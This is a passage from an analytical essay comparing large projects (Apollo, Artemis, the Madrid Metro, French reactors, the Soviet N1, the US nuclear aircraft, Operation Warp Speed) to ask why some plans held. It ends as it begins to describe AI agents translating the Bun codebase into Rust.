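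Time mattered more. The public deadline was still almost three years off, and Grumman's lander was so late that, according to NASA, it could not have landed on the Moon before the summer of 1969. Engineers therefore redesigned the main spacecraft largely while the programme would have been waiting for the lander anyway. NASA says the fire set the overall schedule back by more than a year, but it may have delayed the landing itself by much less.

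Political support allowed NASA to use that time. Webb persuaded President Johnson to let the agency investigate itself instead of appointing an outside commission. The director of NASA's Langley centre led the inquiry, and the board had preliminary findings within a month. Johnson had backed the landing from the beginning, and it had become a kind of memorial to Kennedy after his assassination in 1963. A programme with weaker support might have faced years of outside inquiries, or cancellation.

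The same arrangement was also risky because the agency was judging its own mistakes. The deadline may have contributed to the fire. North American's spacecraft had serious problems in 1966, and managers with more time might have corrected them before putting a crew inside.

### What the deadline cost

Kennedy and Webb disagreed about what Apollo was for. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Webb said he wanted the United States to lead in every part of space research. Kennedy told him that he was "not that interested in space" and that only beating the Soviet Union to the Moon justified spending so much.

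NASA's budget reflected Kennedy's view. It peaked in 1965, four years before the landing, and neither Johnson nor Congress would pay for a large successor. In August 1968 Webb began to shut down Saturn V production because no further missions needed the rocket. In 1970 NASA cancelled three planned landings. One spare Saturn V launched the Skylab space station in 1973, and two never flew. In its last budget request for Apollo, quoted in the Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA explained that the programme's objectives "have been accomplished" and that it needed no more money.

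Some of this followed from the decisions that had let NASA meet the deadline. A small lander and a single rocket were the quickest way to reach the Moon, but they left nothing in orbit that later missions could build on. Assembling the spacecraft in Earth orbit might have given NASA more useful experience for space stations or flights to Mars, and Wiesner made a similar point in 1962. But NASA might then have missed the deadline, and a station would still have needed money that Congress did not want to spend.

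Apollo also used people and money that critics wanted for other work. In 1963 Philip Abelson, whose thermal diffusion process had helped the Manhattan Project, told a Senate committee that scientists he had polled with no connection to NASA opposed the Moon programme by 110 to 3. The poll was informal, but it shows how little of the case for Apollo was based on science. Twelve people walked on the Moon, the last of them in December 1972.

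### Artemis in late 2026

Artemis is NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon and eventually build a base there. When Dreier wrote about it in 2019, the government wanted a landing in 2024. In October 2026 NASA (2026) gave the date as 2028. If NASA meets the new date, the landing will have taken nine years instead of five, a schedule overrun of 80 per cent.

The cost overrun is harder to calculate because there is no baseline. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2021 that the agency would spend $93 billion on the effort between 2012 and 2025, and complained that NASA had no complete estimate for the programme.

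The clearest difference from Apollo is when the money came. Apollo's annual spending rose more than tenfold between 1961 and 1964. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier compared modern spending with Apollo's at the same stage of development, in 2019 prices. NASA had spent $17.5 billion on its new rocket, the Space Launch System, against $60 billion on the Saturn V, and $16.6 billion on the Orion capsule, against $39 billion on Apollo's main spacecraft. The new rocket and the completed capsule had not flown together by then, which Dreier blames on flat budgets.

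The Planetary Society, where Dreier works, concludes that Apollo succeeded partly because it had money when it needed it. This is convincing for the early years, when NASA was building factories and launch pads. It is less convincing for the later years, because Webb was short of money by 1966 and, according to NASA's own history, no amount of funding would have delivered the lander sooner.

Artemis has also lacked a fixed goal. The rocket and capsule survived as their destination changed from asteroids to Mars to the Moon. In February 2026, NASA set aside a planned space station in lunar orbit in favour of a base on the surface (Sauers, 2026, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*). Kennedy's goal stayed the same for eight years under three presidents, so engineers could keep designing for it.

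NASA is also bringing back a rehearsal like Apollo 9's. Artemis III, once intended as the landing mission, will now practice docking in Earth orbit in 2027. Four astronauts will dock with test versions of two landers, one from Blue Origin and one from SpaceX. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that the agency will wait as long as possible before choosing between them for the landing on Artemis IV. Apollo had no second lander, so Artemis is better protected in this respect. But both landers depend on more launches and more work in orbit than Apollo's did, so some of the same problems may delay both.

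NASA again has a rival in China, which plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. That is the date that matters most politically, and it is about two years after NASA's own target of 2028. Webb had a similar margin in 1961, but he kept the earlier date out of the president's speech, whereas NASA has announced its target publicly. In September 2026, Artemis III was already about three months behind schedule and could launch no earlier than summer 2027.

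## The Madrid Metro and the effect of building the same thing many times

Between 1995 and 2007, Madrid's regional government more than doubled the city's metro by building ordinary tunnels and stations dozens of times, whereas Apollo's engineers built a few machines of a kind nobody had built before.

In the regional election of 1995, the parties competed over how much metro they could open in a four-year term, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's case study *Madrid*. The winning People's Party promised 50 kilometres and opened 56. In 1999 it promised another 76 and opened 74. A third programme, for 2003 to 2007, was to add 53 kilometres of metro and 28 of tramway, with 79 stations (Tunnelbuilder's *Madrid* (2006)).

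### Dates and budgets

Individual lines finished close to their planned dates. Robert Preston listed the time allowed for each in Railway Gazette in 2000. An extension of the airport line was scheduled to take 28 months. Manuel Melis Maynar, who ran both the metro and the region's transport works, later said it took 25. Metrosur, a 40-kilometre ring linking five towns south of the city, was scheduled to take 32 months from May 2000 and opened in April 2003, less than three months late.

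The budget record is harder to check. A trade notice published at the opening, Tunnelbuilder's *Madrid Metrosur Commissioned on Schedule* (2003), says the second programme finished within budget. It puts the final cost of the underground sections at €42.1 million per kilometre, including trains, three depots and a substation. The budgets Preston listed for four sections total 274.2 billion pesetas for 54.7 kilometres, or about €30 million per kilometre with trains. The final figure is 40 per cent higher, but the two cover different work. The finished programme was about 20 kilometres longer, and the higher figure leaves out the cheaper surface stretches. The true overrun could be anywhere between zero and 40 per cent.

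### Cost compared with other cities

Madrid's reputation comes from its low cost per kilometre. Flyvbjerg (2013) found studies of how this measure changed over time but none of how it varied between projects. The Transit Costs Project has since built a database of more than 20,000 kilometres of urban rail in 59 countries. It converts costs to dollars at rates that adjust for differences in price levels.

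The Transit Costs Project's *1995-98 program* gives a cost of $35.2 million per kilometre for Madrid's first expansion, and its *1999-2003 program* gives $52.6 million per kilometre for the second. The second figure is probably too high, because the total used to calculate it equals the underground cost per kilometre multiplied by all 75 kilometres, and 17 of those are not in tunnel.

Works in Progress' *How Madrid built its metro cheaply* (2024) calculates that the whole first programme cost about as much as a 2.4-kilometre subway extension in New York. London's Jubilee Line Extension, built in the same years, cost nearly ten times as much per kilometre. New York and London are expensive places to build, so these comparisons exaggerate Madrid's advantage. Other projects in Madrid provide a stricter comparison. Those listed in the Transit Costs Project's *Madrid*, which include extensions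 of two metro lines, cost between $83 million and $94 million per kilometre. Some of their higher cost must come from later prices and deeper work under the city centre. Even so, the difference suggests that the two big programmes had an advantage beyond Madrid's low wages and soft, even soil, which the Eno Center names among the causes of the city's low costs.

Local conditions still affect what a metro costs. In June 2003 Melis told an Irish parliamentary committee that Dublin could build a 12-kilometre metro for €1.05 billion by Christmas 2006 (Oireachtas, *Visit by Spanish Delegation*, 2003). His estimate, which adjusted Madrid's costs for Irish labour and materials, came to about €88 million per kilometre. That was double Madrid's figure for underground lines, even though half of the Dublin line would run above ground. Dublin did not build the line. Melis had warned the committee that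 Irish law and administration could make it cost much more than he estimated.

### Six machines and nine engineers

Flyvbjerg, quoted in APM's *Madrid Metro extension*, attributes Madrid's low cost to the builders' speed and says that speed and cost are connected. APM, a British professional body for project managers, also credits proven technology and modular design, which means building a large thing from many copies of a small, tested unit.

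The speed came mostly from working in many places at once. The Eno Center says that Madrid's tunnelling machines averaged 86 metres a day, against 21 metres on a recent project in Los Angeles. The Madrid figure is probably a total for several machines, because Preston reports an average of 16.1 metres a day for one machine on the airport line, and six at that pace would cover 97 metres. One machine would have needed about six and a half years to bore the first programme's 38 kilometres of tunnel, while six could do it in 13 months.

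A metro is easy to divide in this way. Melis contrasted it with a dam, which engineers have to build from the foundation up. His crews tunnelled day and night, and fitted track and overhead lines in one part of a tunnel while others were still digging the next. Melis said that already having the machines saved a year on the second programme.

The stations were shallow and plain, and shared a design as far as possible. Works in Progress contrasts them with the Jubilee Line Extension, where a different architect designed each station. Madrid also chose signalling that other railways had used for decades, and needed only about three weeks between finishing a line and opening it. London's Elizabeth line, with a complex new system, needed three years of trial running. Madrid's engineers did try some new equipment, including a rigid overhead power rail that they planned to use at higher speeds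 than anyone had before, but they knew how it behaved because they had installed it on slower lines in the first programme.

Nine engineers from the regional government directed the first programme, with four specialists in soil and rock and help from the metro's own staff. They hired no outside project manager. Political questions, such as whether to move a station, got an answer within 24 hours. For the second programme the region set up a public company, MINTRA, which had 150 to 200 staff and could pay more than the civil service.

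MINTRA split the work into contracts that rarely exceeded €200 million, so a dispute with one builder did not stop the others. The contracts had a fixed price but also a list of agreed rates for extra work, which spared the parties the kind of argument Fujitsu had with the Department of Health. Price made up only 30 per cent of a bid's score in the first programme and, according to Melis, 10 per cent in the latest round. He thought the cheapest bidder would bring poor equipment, and that a single collapse would delay the work by a year.

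Melis did not trust estimates, including those of engineers like himself. He advised the Irish to add 30 per cent to the budget and keep the extra money secret from the contractors, who would otherwise count on receiving it. Webb did something similar at NASA, but Melis could base his figure on completed metro lines.

### Passengers, debt and sinking houses

In 2000 the metro expected Metrosur to carry up to 140,000 passengers a day in its first year. Works in Progress reports almost a billion trips between 2003 and 2024, or roughly 125,000 a day. That average, which includes the pandemic, is about a tenth below the forecast. This is a good result compared with other rail projects, which typically carry a third fewer passengers than expected.

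*La ampliación del Metro en la periferia de Madrid (1999-2011)* (Alonso-Neira, Gallego-Losada and Pires-Jiménez, 2013) found that passenger growth on the outer lines soon slowed. Metrosur's passenger numbers rose by 73 per cent in 2004, partly because the line had been open for less than nine months of 2003, then by 10 per cent in 2005 and about 4 per cent in each of the next two years. Most new lines follow this pattern, so it is weak evidence of a planning error. The paper is more critical of the politics, pointing out that the openings fell in the months before elections.

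Melis claimed that the first programme paid for itself in less than six years. He said it saved passengers 23 million hours a year, valued at €10 to €12 an hour, or €230 million to €276 million a year. At that rate, the programme's cost of €1,579 million would be recovered in 5.7 to 6.9 years. The calculation leaves out running costs and interest, as well as the benefits of cleaner air and emptier roads. Unless the hours saved are badly exaggerated, the metro was worth building.

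The debt looks worse in hindsight. The region borrowed as much as 80 per cent of the cost of some lines. MINTRA counted as a private company, so its borrowing did not appear in the government's accounts, although lenders assumed that the government would back it. When the financial crisis reached Spain, the money ran out, and Madrid has opened only 7.6 kilometres of metro since 2008. Works in Progress says that the expansion did not end because of any flaw of its own. The Eno Center says that hidden borrowing like this by many public bodies deepened the crisis. Madrid's metro accounted for a small part of that borrowing, but keeping the debt off the government's accounts meant that voters saw the new lines open before they were told how much they owed.

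The worst failure came on Line 7B, an eastern extension that opened in 2007. The region changed the route in April 2006, a year and a half into construction, to reach a planned hospital. According to La Marea's *Las vidas derruidas por el metro en San Fernando de Henares* (2023), engineers had not recommended the route that was built. In 2008 the ground near a pumping shaft began to move. A 2015 survey found gypsum and highly soluble salts just above and below the tunnel, so any water that leaked in could dissolve the ground and leave cavities. The Comunidad de Madrid's *Informe final sobre las actuaciones integrales realizadas en la línea 7B* describes more than a decade of injections, closures and repairs. The authorities had to demolish many families' homes.

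The line reopened in November 2025. By April 2026 the region had spent €171.2 million on its recovery and paid €13 million in compensation, according to the Comunidad de Madrid (2026). At the second programme's unit cost, the affected contract's 4.8 kilometres of tunnel would have cost about €200 million to build, so the repairs nearly doubled the cost. Statistics that stop at a line's opening leave out these later costs. Crews who have repeatedly used a method safely in one kind of ground may be slower to notice that the ground has changed.

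### The learning curve

Repetition can lower costs in several ways. Designers draw a station once and use the drawings many times. Crews get faster. If the first station has a fault, engineers can correct it in the ones they have not started. Economists summarise these effects in the learning curve, which assumes that the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage each time the total number built doubles:

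C_n = C_1 · n^(log2(1 − r))

Suppose the first station costs €100 million and the cost per station falls by 20 per cent each time the number built doubles. The second station then costs €80 million, the fourth €64 million and the eighth €51 million. Reaching 64 stations takes six doublings, so the last one costs €100 million × 0.8⁶, or about €26 million. All 64 together cost about €2.4 billion, compared with €6.4 billion if builders learned nothing from repetition.

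Most of the saving comes early. The cost per station halves over the first eight stations, while going from 64 to 128 lowers it by only another €5 million. A project of one or two very large units therefore misses most of the savings.

Repetition also makes the total cost easier to predict. If the cost of each station has a standard deviation of 40 per cent, the total for 64 stations has one of only 5 per cent (40 / √64), because expensive stations and cheap ones offset each other. As with the parallel routes to the atomic bomb, this holds only if the errors are independent. If a quarter of the variance comes from something all stations share, such as steel prices or a fault in the standard design, the standard deviation of the total is about 20 per cent, and building more stations barely reduces it.

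Madrid's own figures do not show a falling curve:

| Programme | Cost per kilometre, in € million | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 28 | All lines, with trains |
| 1999–2003 | 42 | Underground sections, with trains and depots |
| 2003–2007 | 53 | Planned cost of metro infrastructure, without trains or depots |

The first two figures come from the Transit Costs Project and Tunnelbuilder, and the third from Alonso-Neira and colleagues. Inflation and the first programme's surface track explain much of the increase between the first and second programmes. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year and a kilometre on the surface cost a third as much as one underground, the first programme's underground sections cost about €40 million per kilometre in 2001 prices, almost the same as the second's. The third programme cost more even after inflation, and its figure excludes the trains.

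If r was 20 per cent, counted from the first standard station, the second programme's stations should have cost 38 per cent less on average than the first's. Nobody has published costs for the stations alone, so they may have become cheaper while other parts of the work became more expensive. But strong learning should still have had some visible effect on total costs. Repetition seems to have helped Madrid more by letting it build quickly and avoid expensive mistakes from the start than by making each new kilometre cheaper.

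### Many small units against a few large ones

Evidence from other industries generally favours small units. *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (Wilson and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies by the size and cost of a single unit, from solar panels and electric bicycles to power stations with carbon capture. The smaller technologies tended to spread faster, carry less risk for investors and show higher learning rates. This agrees with the low overruns of wind and solar farms in Flyvbjerg's database. The evidence is only correlational, though, and small products differ from power stations in ways other than size, since factories make solar panels by the million while each large plant has to suit its site and satisfy its own regulators.

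Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to solve big problems*, made a similar comparison of 203 space missions. They found that SpaceX, which repeatedly flies versions of the same rocket, worked at a tenth of the cost of NASA's one-off missions and twice as fast, with almost no cost overruns. The gap is too large to ignore, but the two organisations were doing different jobs. Many of NASA's missions were scientific probes that only needed to be built once, and SpaceX started with decades of NASA's research and NASA as a customer.

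These comparisons can hide the savings that come from size. A power station 16 times the size of another usually costs much less than 16 times as much, because a bigger tank or boiler needs less steel for each unit of output. Suppose a country can build either 64 small plants or four large ones with the same total output, and r is 20 per cent in both cases. The 64 small plants together cost 24 times as much as the first one. The four large plants are cheaper only if the first of them costs less than 7.6 times as much as the first small plant. By an old rule of thumb in chemical engineering, that ratio is about 5.3, which makes the large plants cheaper. The case for small units is therefore weaker where they don't bring faster learning, shorter construction or fewer disasters.

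### Why French reactors became dearer

Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that the cost of French reactors per unit of capacity, after inflation, more than tripled between the first generation and the last. He called this "negative learning". Conditions in France should have been ideal for the learning curve to work. From the 1970s a single state-owned utility, Électricité de France, built 58 reactors of one basic type, with steady political support and the same few suppliers. In the formula, a tripling over 58 units corresponds to an r of about −21 per cent, meaning that the cost rose by about a fifth each time the number of reactors built doubled.

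Grubler had to reconstruct part of his data because the utility had not published what each reactor cost. In 2012 France's national audit office released construction costs, which Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) used in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*. They concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the increase, and that costs rose mostly when the utility moved to a larger reactor. Among reactors of the same design, later ones showed signs of benefiting from experience. Reactors with better safety records had also cost more to build.

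The newer data are the better guide to the size of the increase. The two studies disagree less about its causes than they seem to, since Grubler also blamed the move away from a standard design, especially in the last four reactors. France built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts, then 20 of about 1,300, then four of about 1,450. Each change brought new drawings, new parts and new faults to find, and the final series was too short to recover the expense. The builders therefore got much less practice than they would have from building one design 58 times.

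## What separates the plans that held from the plans that broke

The Manhattan Project and Apollo reached goals that nobody had reached before, and Madrid opened most of its new metro lines close to the promised dates. The original plans for HS2, the NHS programme and Sentinel failed, although HS2 and Sentinel may still reach their goals. The table rates the six cases on eight conditions that might explain the difference. For dependence and opposition, a low rating is favourable.

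| Condition | HS2 | NHS programme | Sentinel | Atomic bomb | Apollo | Madrid Metro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the goal | Medium: scope changed | Low: hospitals' needs unsettled | Medium: missile clear, silos not | High | High | High |
| Authority to decide | Low: split between company and department | Medium: little hold over hospitals | Low before the restructuring | High | High | High |
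| Slack | Low | Low | Low | Very high | High, mostly in time | Low |
| Maturity of the technology | Medium | Medium | Medium | Very low | Medium | High |
| Testing before committing | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High | High, on earlier lines |
| Dependence between parts | High | High | High | High, with backups | High, strictly controlled | Low |
| Repetition | Low | Planned, then lost | Planned, not begun | Low | Low | High |
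| Opposition from people affected | High | Medium | Low | Low, under secrecy | Low | Low |

All three successes had a clear goal and someone with the authority to make decisions, and none of the other projects fully had either. Mature technology and slack don't distinguish the successes, because the bomb used the least mature technology of all the projects and Madrid had little slack.

### Two routes to success

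Plans needed less slack when the work was familiar. Madrid's engineers needed little because they were repeating work they understood. The builders of the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket still had to find solutions, and they had enough money or time to recover when an approach failed. HS2, the NHS programme and Sentinel also involved a good deal of new work, but officials committed early to a price or a design, with reserves suited to familiar work.

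A simple model shows why this middle position is dangerous. Suppose costs follow a normal curve centred on the estimate. For familiar work with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, a reserve of 8.4 per cent gives an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget. For partly new work with a standard deviation of 50 per cent, the same reserve gives only a 57 per cent chance. When costs do exceed the budget, the average excess is 37 per cent of the estimate for the partly new work, compared with 6 per cent for the familiar work. Real costs have fatter tails than a normal curve, so the actual danger is greater.

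The NHS programme supports this explanation because its results varied even though the same department ran all of it. The broadband network and the largely standard system for London's mental health trusts worked, but most of the systems for general hospitals were not delivered.

HS2 and Sentinel are weak evidence against the phased control that Lenfle and Loch criticise, because in both cases officials approved the next phase before engineers had finished the previous one.

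The two approaches also produce different kinds of success. Repetition helped Madrid keep to its plan. The search for the bomb reached its goal but cost about five times the estimate, which would have been a disaster for a railway.

### The problem of hindsight

With only six cases and eight conditions, patterns could easily arise by chance. If coin tosses decided every rating, there would be a 22 per cent chance that at least one condition would perfectly separate the three successes from the three failures. The chance that two or more would do so is about 2 per cent, but it would be higher if the conditions tend to occur together, as a clear goal and firm authority probably do.

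Hindsight is a bigger worry than luck, because anyone who knows that Apollo landed on the Moon is likely to judge its goal clear and its managers decisive. A better test is to look for programmes that had several of the same conditions but failed.

### The N1 Moon rocket

The Soviet Union planned to land a cosmonaut on the Moon using a giant rocket called the N1. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had led the teams behind the first satellite and the first human spaceflight. The landing programme cost 4.5 billion roubles, according to a Soviet newspaper article cited in *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014). The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and each flight failed before the first stage finished burning. The second destroyed a launch pad 13 days before Apollo 11 took off.

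The Soviet Union did not approve a moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*. Engineers had been working on the N1 rocket since 1960 for a vague mix of purposes, including military missions, a space station and perhaps flights to Mars. A landing required lifting 95 tons into orbit instead of the planned 75, so they had to stretch a design they had already settled.

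The armed forces, which controlled most of the space budget, never wanted the rocket. Siddiqi describes how Korolev's team invented military uses for it to win approval, while senior officers did not understand why they needed one so powerful. In 1965 the defence minister told colleagues that the country could not afford flights to the Moon.

Nobody could permanently settle disputes. Korolev wanted engines that burned very cold propellants, such as liquid oxygen, because they lift more for their weight and the alternatives were often highly toxic. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine designer, favoured propellants that can stay in a missile's tanks for long periods, because his last attempt at a large liquid-oxygen engine had ended in repeated explosions on the test stand.

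A commission sided with Korolev in 1962, but Glushko refused to build the engines. The work went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft-engine designer new to rockets. In 1967 Glushko and another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, won approval for a competing Moon rocket, the UR-700, which the government soon cancelled. At NASA, by contrast, von Braun gave up his own centre's plan for reaching the Moon and worked on the one the agency chose.

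The Soviet Union thus had several routes to the Moon, but they competed for the same factories and budgets, which weakened them all. Siddiqi explains that the commission overseeing weapons and space often approved several proposals for a single requirement because it feared offending the designers' political patrons. Erickson (2018) adds in *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race* that the Soviet Union spent about twice the share of its national output on space that the United States did, but far less in total.

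Because money and time were short, managers launched the N1 without first firing its complete first stage on the ground. The stage had 30 engines, while the Saturn V's had five much larger ones. If each engine has a 99 per cent chance of working and failures are independent, all 30 work in 74 per cent of launches and all five in 95 per cent. A rocket can survive losing an engine only if the others adjust correctly, and the safest place to check that is on a test stand.

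NASA also flew a complete new rocket on the first attempt in its all-up tests, but Apollo's engineers had already found many faults on the ground. Erickson reports that Grumman recorded 14,247 test failures and anomalies while developing the lunar lander and could explain all but 22, and that it replaced the parts involved in those 22 anyway.

Leonid Voskresensky, one of Korolev's deputies, argued for a ground-test facility for the N1 and resigned in 1964 when he lost. That was more than four years before the first launch, so this evidence does not depend on hindsight. Other parts of the story are harder to check. Erickson takes much of his detail from Siddiqi's earlier books, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Erickson also blames the Soviet system as a whole, which seems too broad, because the same system had put the first satellite into orbit.

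### The American nuclear-powered aircraft

The United States spent 15 years and about $1.04 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which could have stayed in the air far longer than a conventional one. President Kennedy ended the programme in March 1961, two months before his Moon speech. In its review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program, GAO found that no aircraft had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype.

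On paper, the programme resembled the Manhattan Project. It had about half as much money, some of the country's best engineering companies and two competing ways of heating the air in a jet engine. General Electric spent about $560 million on a design that passed the air directly through the reactor, and Pratt & Whitney spent about $280 million on one that used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the engine. From 1952, one officer headed both the Air Force's and the Atomic Energy Commission's parts of the work.

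That officer managed the programme but couldn't set its goal. Between April 1952 and March 1961, the programme had eight successive objectives, which lasted 13 months on average. At different times its engineers were supposed to demonstrate flight, do applied research, build a weapon and prepare a flying missile launcher. Arnold Air Force Base's *History in Two* reports that the defence secretary abruptly cancelled the flight programme in 1953, when the Air Force was aiming for a first flight in 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission waited more than two years for the Pentagon to decide one major policy question.

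GAO identified $17.1 million of buildings and equipment that were used little or not at all for their intended purpose. The largest item was an $8.1 million flight-test facility in Idaho, which by October 1962 had been used only for incidental storage. These losses were under 2 per cent of total spending. The engineers' wasted effort probably cost more, but GAO thought it was impossible to calculate the full effect of the changes.

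Changing goals may not have caused the failure. The Air Force told GAO that it had good reasons to change them, as the technology and its own needs developed. Ballistic missiles and better conventional bombers were making a nuclear aircraft less useful. Officials and advisers also disagreed about the technical prospects. In May 1959 advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission judged that engineers could build an engine to fly an experimental aircraft. Two months later the Pentagon's research director wrote that even an aircraft that could "just barely fly" was at least four years away.

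A stable goal might therefore have produced an aircraft that nobody needed. The early forecast was at least realistic about the difficulty. According to the chronology *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a 1948 study estimated that the aircraft would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion. The government cancelled the project less than 13 years later, after spending about half that sum, so it never tested the forecast. Cancelling was probably right, but the declining need for the aircraft was a reason to do it sooner.

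### Conditions that still discriminate

The two failures rule out several easy explanations for the success of the bomb and Apollo:

| Condition | Atomic bomb | Apollo | N1 | Nuclear aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public spending | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less than Apollo | Yes |
| Talented engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several technical routes | Yes | Only on paper | Yes, sharing scarce resources | Yes |
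| Sponsor that kept to the goal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone able to settle disputes | Yes | Yes | No | Not over the goal |
| Slack | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in time |
| Thorough tests before the critical step | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

Both successes had a sponsor that kept to its goal and a person who could end disputes, and the two failures had neither. Money, talent and parallel routes were not enough. Slack and testing clearly distinguish Apollo from the N1, but they don't explain why the nuclear aircraft failed, since it had years to spare and had run jet engines on reactor heat in ground tests.

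Even the two remaining conditions call for caution. A sponsor may keep to a goal because the work is going well, so the success could explain the commitment. Managers also cannot control whether something else replaces the need for their project. Missiles replaced much of the need for a nuclear bomber, while Kennedy's goal stayed useful for eight years partly because nothing replaced it.

Firm commitment is not enough either. The Pentagon always wanted Sentinel, but its plan still broke because nobody had checked the silos properly. Commitment keeps a project going long enough to solve its problems, but it can also prolong a bad project. Public opposition explains little in these comparisons, since neither the N1 nor the nuclear aircraft failed because of protests.

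### Operation Warp Speed

The US health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, on 15 May 2020. It aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. It is a useful further check because it had a clear goal, a strong sponsor and generous funding, but was otherwise very different from building a bomb or a Moon rocket.

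Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines based on three technologies. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that companies ran some clinical trial stages at the same time and started large-scale manufacturing before the trials finished. According to a separate GAO review, the production contracts for all six vaccines date from between July and November 2020, so the government committed to production before regulators had authorised any of them.

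Paying for factories early was a sensible gamble. Suppose a factory costs $500 million and its vaccine has a 40 per cent chance of authorisation. Building it immediately wastes $300 million on average, but saves months if the vaccine works. By the end of 2020 the departments had committed about $13 billion, less than 1 per cent of the $2 trillion emergency package that Congress passed that March. Shortening the pandemic even slightly would have justified the cost.

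All six companies collected data on safety and antibodies from small groups before starting large trials, so they did not take the same kind of gamble with safety. In December 2020, regulators authorised two vaccines, each about 95 per cent effective, and the first Americans outside the trials received their injections on 14 December.

Deliveries were slower. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, or 21 per cent of the 300 million. At two doses each, that was enough for about 32 million people. The programme met its date for the first doses but, according to GAO, had not yet met its production goal.

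Developing several vaccines in parallel reduced the risk of scientific failure more than the risk of manufacturing delays. If one vaccine failed its trial, another could still succeed. But the manufacturers needed many of the same chemicals, machines and trained workers. Some supplies that used to arrive in a week took four to 12 weeks, and adding another vaccine could make such shortages worse. The government responded by giving 18 supply contracts legal priority and asking the defence department to lend 16 quality-control staff.

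The delivery target may have been useful even though the programme missed it. Moncef Slaoui, who led the scientific work, said in an NPR interview carried by WGCU News (2021) that his team needed aggressive timelines while knowing it might not meet them. A target that might be missed is reasonable for a team trying to make vaccines quickly, but less so for hospitals and states planning vaccinations around it.

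The result fits the search route, in which a project reaches its technical goal but may miss parts of its plan. It is an imperfect test because the technology was more mature than the bomb's. Some companies could reuse data from earlier vaccines of the same type, while the builders of the first reactor had no earlier reactor to learn from. The operation is also well known because it succeeded, so using it as a check brings back some of the hindsight problem.

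### Preparation before approval

Large samples offer a better test of the other route, in which planners remove uncertainty before they commit. The best-known evidence comes from Edward Merrow, whose consultancy, Independent Project Analysis, evaluates projects for the companies that own them. His 2011 book, *Industrial Megaprojects*, draws on 318 projects, mostly in oil, gas, chemicals and mining.

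ABA Construction Forum (2021) reports from a talk by Merrow that 35 per cent of megaprojects succeed, compared with about 63 per cent of major projects costing less than $500 million. He judges success by five measures covering cost, schedule and production problems. Results differ between industries, and the Construction Industry Institute quotes his figure of close to 78 per cent failure for oil and gas megaprojects.

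Merrow argues that the sponsor's work before approval decides most of the outcome. He divides it into three tasks:

- "shaping", which means getting the parties to agree on the project
- collecting correct and complete technical data
- "front-end loading", which means fully defining the project before work starts.

Each of the three troubled cases neglected at least one of these tasks. The NHS programme signed contracts before consulting most of its staff, Sentinel's planners had poor data on the silos, and HS2 started construction with an immature design.

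Independent Project Analysis' *Edward Merrow Reveals Why Megaprojects Fail in ‘Project Manager’ Magazine Cover Story* calls front-end loading the most reliable predictor of a megaproject's results. Merrow explains that the firm assesses projects before the final investment decision, when nobody knows how they will end, so its ratings of preparation should suffer less from hindsight than the case-study ratings of Apollo or HS2.

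But a good predictor is not necessarily a cause. Suppose 70 per cent of easy projects and 20 per cent of hard ones succeed, however well they are prepared. If companies prepare 80 out of 100 easy projects well but only 20 out of 100 hard ones, 60 per cent of the well-prepared projects will succeed, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Preparation will appear to double the chance of success even though it has no effect. A convincing study would have to compare projects of similar difficulty.

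Another problem is that Merrow measures success mainly against the promises made at the investment decision. As with England's roads, better results may reflect more realistic promises rather than cheaper building.

Random error is a minor concern, because with 318 projects the margin around a success rate of 35 per cent is only about five percentage points. How the projects entered the database matters more. They came from about 100 owner companies, the data are private, and the consultancy sells the kind of assessment that its findings recommend. Nearly 70 per cent were joint ventures, in which several owners share decisions, so the results may not apply to a project with one strong sponsor. The findings may still be true, but outsiders cannot check how much these weaknesses affect them.

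Merrow's advice to Oil & Gas IQ that "speed kills" in megaprojects, because companies in a hurry cut corners, also seems to conflict with the wartime bomb and the pandemic vaccines. Speed is probably dangerous when a project has no backups. An oil company that starts early to earn revenue sooner rarely builds a second plant in case the first one fails. The Manhattan Project and Warp Speed paid for backups in advance, expecting some efforts to fail, and their sponsors thought delay would lead to more deaths.

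Even familiar work cannot be fully planned in advance. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Successful Project Managers Do* says that managers may face unexpected events almost daily, from a supplier's bankruptcy to contradictory advice from consultants. It also describes 23 NASA project managers who walked out of a training course because they found the agency's standard procedures too restrictive. NASA later let managers adapt those procedures to their projects. The sample is small and anecdotal, but it is a reason to leave managers some freedom after approval, even when the plan is thorough.

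## What AI systems have shown so far on large planned work

In May 2026 one engineer directed AI agents that translated 535,496 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps. These agents wrote code, ran it and fixed what failed. The job cost far less than a megaproject, but Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* ranked it among the largest publicly visible AI code conversions. Like Madrid's metro, it was familiar work, because a finished version of the program already existed.

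### Translating Bun

The code belongs to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes the translation in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He has a stake in how the work is seen, because Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and the agents were copies of a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

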